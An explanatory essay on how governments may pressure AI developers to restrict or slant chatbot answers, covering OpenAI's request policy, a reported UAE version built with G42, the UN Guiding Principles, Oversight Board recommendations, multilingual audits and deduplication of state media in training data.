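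OpenAI (2026) explains how it handles individual demands in its *Government User Data Request Policy*, in force since January 2026. An official who wants OpenAI to remove or restrict content must write from a government email address, explain the legal basis and identify the content precisely. OpenAI considers its terms of use, the legal basis and the effect on users' human rights before deciding how far to comply.

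This procedure suits a demand about a particular image or conversation better than a demand to change what a model tells everyone about a protest. Under the policy, OpenAI promises to warn users before it gives a government their data, except in emergencies or when the law forbids it, but only reserves the right to tell them when a government wants content restricted.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page has a similar gap. It gives no count of government demands to restrict or change a model's answers. The government requests it counts between January and June 2026 are all for information about users: 146 for users' content, 620 for other user data and 28 emergency requests.

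### A reported version for the United Arab Emirates

The best-known example of adaptation with a local partner comes from a press report. On the day OpenAI published its limits, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the company was working with G42, an Emirati AI group, on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI officials said it was for the government's own use. It would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who worked on the project said the Emirates hoped it would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

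That last detail comes from a single unnamed source and describes what the customer wanted, not what OpenAI had agreed to supply; the two sides were still negotiating. OpenAI also planned to keep offering the global ChatGPT in the Emirates, adapted to local law, with notices when a restriction applied. Residents could then still use a product covered by the stronger promises, and the version with the political line would be used mainly by officials. The arrangement would be much worse if the government later put that version in schools.

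G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. An investment company that G42 backs bought OpenAI shares in 2025, and Albergotti expected Abu Dhabi to be important again as OpenAI sought another $50 billion. A developer seeking money from investors tied to a government might find that government's requests hard to refuse, even if no law required it to agree.

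OpenAI would adapt the model through post-training, since retraining from scratch would cost too much. OpenAI would therefore do some of the work itself, which matters under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Asare-Kyei (2026) writes in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* that Anthropic and OpenAI both publish how many government requests for users' prompts and the model's replies they receive, how many they comply with, and how many accounts the requests affect. But these companies reveal almost nothing about what governments ask for.

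Google and Meta publish information on government requests to remove content from their older services, such as search and social media. The Oversight Board notes that Google's AI Principles and the original version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude refer to human rights. These references are general, so a user in Riyadh can't tell from them what the company will do when Saudi law conflicts with those rights. The Board wrote in July 2026 that it was unclear how AI companies handle such conflicts. OpenAI is a partial exception, because it had published its approach to legally required omissions five months earlier.

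Meta has also released models with open weights. A local partner can download and adapt such a model without negotiating each restriction with Meta, so a promise about how Meta runs its own services does little to protect the partner's users.

### The UN Guiding Principles

The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights set out what states and companies should do to prevent abuses. They are not a treaty, and they distinguish a company's responsibility to respect human rights from its legal liability. That responsibility applies everywhere, whether or not the local government meets its own obligations.

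Under Principle 23, companies should obey the law wherever they operate and respect internationally recognised human rights. If they can't fully do both, they should respect the principles of those rights as far as circumstances permit and be able to show what they did. They should treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as seriously as legal compliance.

How much a company must do also depends on its part in the harm. Under Principle 19, a company that causes or contributes to an abuse should stop doing so. If the abuse is linked to its products only through another organisation, the company should use whatever influence it has over that organisation. If it has too little, it can try to gain more, for instance by working with other companies. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, weighing whether leaving would itself harm people's rights.

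Under these rules, a developer that works through a partner is still responsible for its own role. If it trains a model to follow a monarchy's political line, it contributes to any resulting censorship. A developer that only sells access to a general model is less directly connected, but it still has to use its influence, for example by writing limits into the contract.

Suppose the government in the earlier example demands that the chatbot refuse to explain how to make explosives, leave the police shooting out of its answers, tell users who ask about it that the police killed nobody, and report those users. The developer can accept the rule on explosives because it doesn't conflict with human rights.

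The omission does conflict with them, but the developer has options besides full obedience and leaving. BIICL, a British legal research institute, lists complying in a different way, challenging the law in court, delaying, "responsible non-compliance" and leaving. The developer could ask for the legal basis in writing, interpret it narrowly, and block only direct questions about the shooting, showing a notice when it does. If the country's courts are independent, it could sue.

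The developer should refuse the other two demands, to give false answers and to report users, even if that means leaving. A false answer, unlike a notice, gives users no hint that they should look elsewhere. Reporting users could lead to their imprisonment or torture, and the developer would have directly helped cause it.

An article by Reuters Events calls the Guiding Principles only a partial answer, because a company sometimes can't both obey the law and respect human rights. This criticism is fair, since the principles don't say exactly when a company should break the law or leave. An executive who wanted to keep a profitable market could describe almost any compromise as the best one possible. Developers could reduce this temptation by publishing in advance which demands would make them leave. The decision will be harder once they have an office, staff and large customers in the country.

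### The Oversight Board's recommendations

After testing how models respond to requests for political criticism, the Oversight Board recommended that developers publicly explain how they respond to government requests that affect a model's answers, whether those requests come during training, during pre-release checks or after release. Developers should also publish a policy for demands that conflict with human rights law.

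The Board wants users to receive a clear notice when a legal restriction causes a refusal or changes an answer, and wants the notice to name the country and the restriction. It also wants notices when company policy or informal government pressure causes a refusal or changes an answer. Companies that build products on the model should receive this information in standard documentation. Otherwise, a bank or a school could buy a chatbot without knowing that it inherited a restriction from the model.

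The Board also wants developers to check whether their models have picked up repressive norms by accident, from the choice of training data through testing and release. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Board member Suzor says this matters even if no government has asked for anything, because careless development, rather than deliberate censorship, could explain many of the refusals. He calls for continuing assessment by both independent experts and the companies.

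It is hard to get governments to disclose these requests. Asare-Kyei, also a Board member, describes freedom of information requests that the Board sent to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain. It asked the agencies whether they had sought users' prompts or the models' replies, or tried to influence what models say. Fifteen agencies replied formally, and none supplied the information.

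Most said they had no such information or no relevant policy. India's Election Commission refused, citing trade secrets and other commercial grounds, and refused again on appeal. London's Metropolitan Police would not confirm or deny that it held most of the information. Britain's technology ministry said answering would cost too much, then did not reply when the Board narrowed its questions.

These replies don't show that any agency pressed a developer, and some agencies may have had nothing to disclose. The Board also chose countries with workable information laws, so the results don't cover the most repressive governments. The results do show that the public would need to learn about such pressure from companies.

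The main objection to relying on companies is that the law may forbid them to disclose a demand. Publishing a secret order could also endanger a company's local staff, and the Guiding Principles say that disclosures should not put employees or affected people at risk. A developer might still be able to publish yearly totals or a general description of the subjects it restricts. If it can't tell users anything, it has a stronger reason to leave, because users would mistake a censored answer for a complete one.

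### Audits in several languages

Independent audits can reveal some restrictions that a developer may not disclose. An auditor could send the same questions from inside and outside a country and compare the answers. The audit would have to include the consumer app, because a test of the underlying model, like the Board's, can miss filters that apply only in the app or only in one country.

Testers should also ask the model the same questions in several languages, since models favour some governments more in one language than in another. The Board's test needed up to 1,400 requests for each model, so repeating it in ten languages would take up to 14,000. Software could send these easily, but people fluent in each language would have to check that the translations were equivalent and the automated judgements sound.

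If a model answers a question differently in Persian and English, either answer could be wrong. The Persian one might repeat propaganda, or the English one might leave out something Iranians know well. Auditors therefore need some questions with verifiable answers, such as whether a named journalist is in prison. They should also keep some questions secret and replace them regularly, because developers could train a model to do well on the published ones.

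### Removing duplicated state text

Developers can also remove repeated passages from the training data. When hundreds of websites print the same government article, a developer could keep one copy, so that the model still learns the official position without training on it hundreds of times. In *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, Hendrix (2026) highlights a call by the researchers who studied Chinese state media for developers to examine their training text more carefully in every language.

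Nobody has shown how much removing copies would change a large commercial model, since the researchers only tested adding state news to small ones. Removing copies also doesn't restore the criticism that censors deleted, so a developer would need to find more independent writing in the same language, perhaps by paying exiled newspapers.

Software that looks for identical wording would miss text that propagandists had reworded. Hendrix quotes a warning from McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, that state-backed outlets increasingly imitate legitimate media and try to get their claims into AI models. Developers could identify such outlets one by one, but they would then be deciding which publishers deserve less influence. Rules based on repetition are easier to defend because they apply to a press release from any government or company.

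### Competition among models

Competition helps when users can leave a restricted model for a freer one. Albergotti points out that people in countries with strict censorship may turn to open models on their own computers, and that some of these models are becoming small enough to run on phones. Dissidents could adapt and share such models. Open models would also reduce the harm when a foreign company leaves, because people could keep the copies they had downloaded.

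A government can make every supplier follow the same rules, block the sites that distribute open models, or punish people who possess an unapproved one. Companies may also compete for a contract by offering to censor more than their rivals. Suppliers' home governments could limit this competition by requiring every company to disclose political restrictions in the models it exports.

Even in a free market, competition does little if customers can't tell how the products differ. A school in Nairobi can compare prices in minutes, but it can't easily test how ten models describe Kenya's elections in Swahili. If auditors ran those tests and published the results, the school could consider them before signing a contract.
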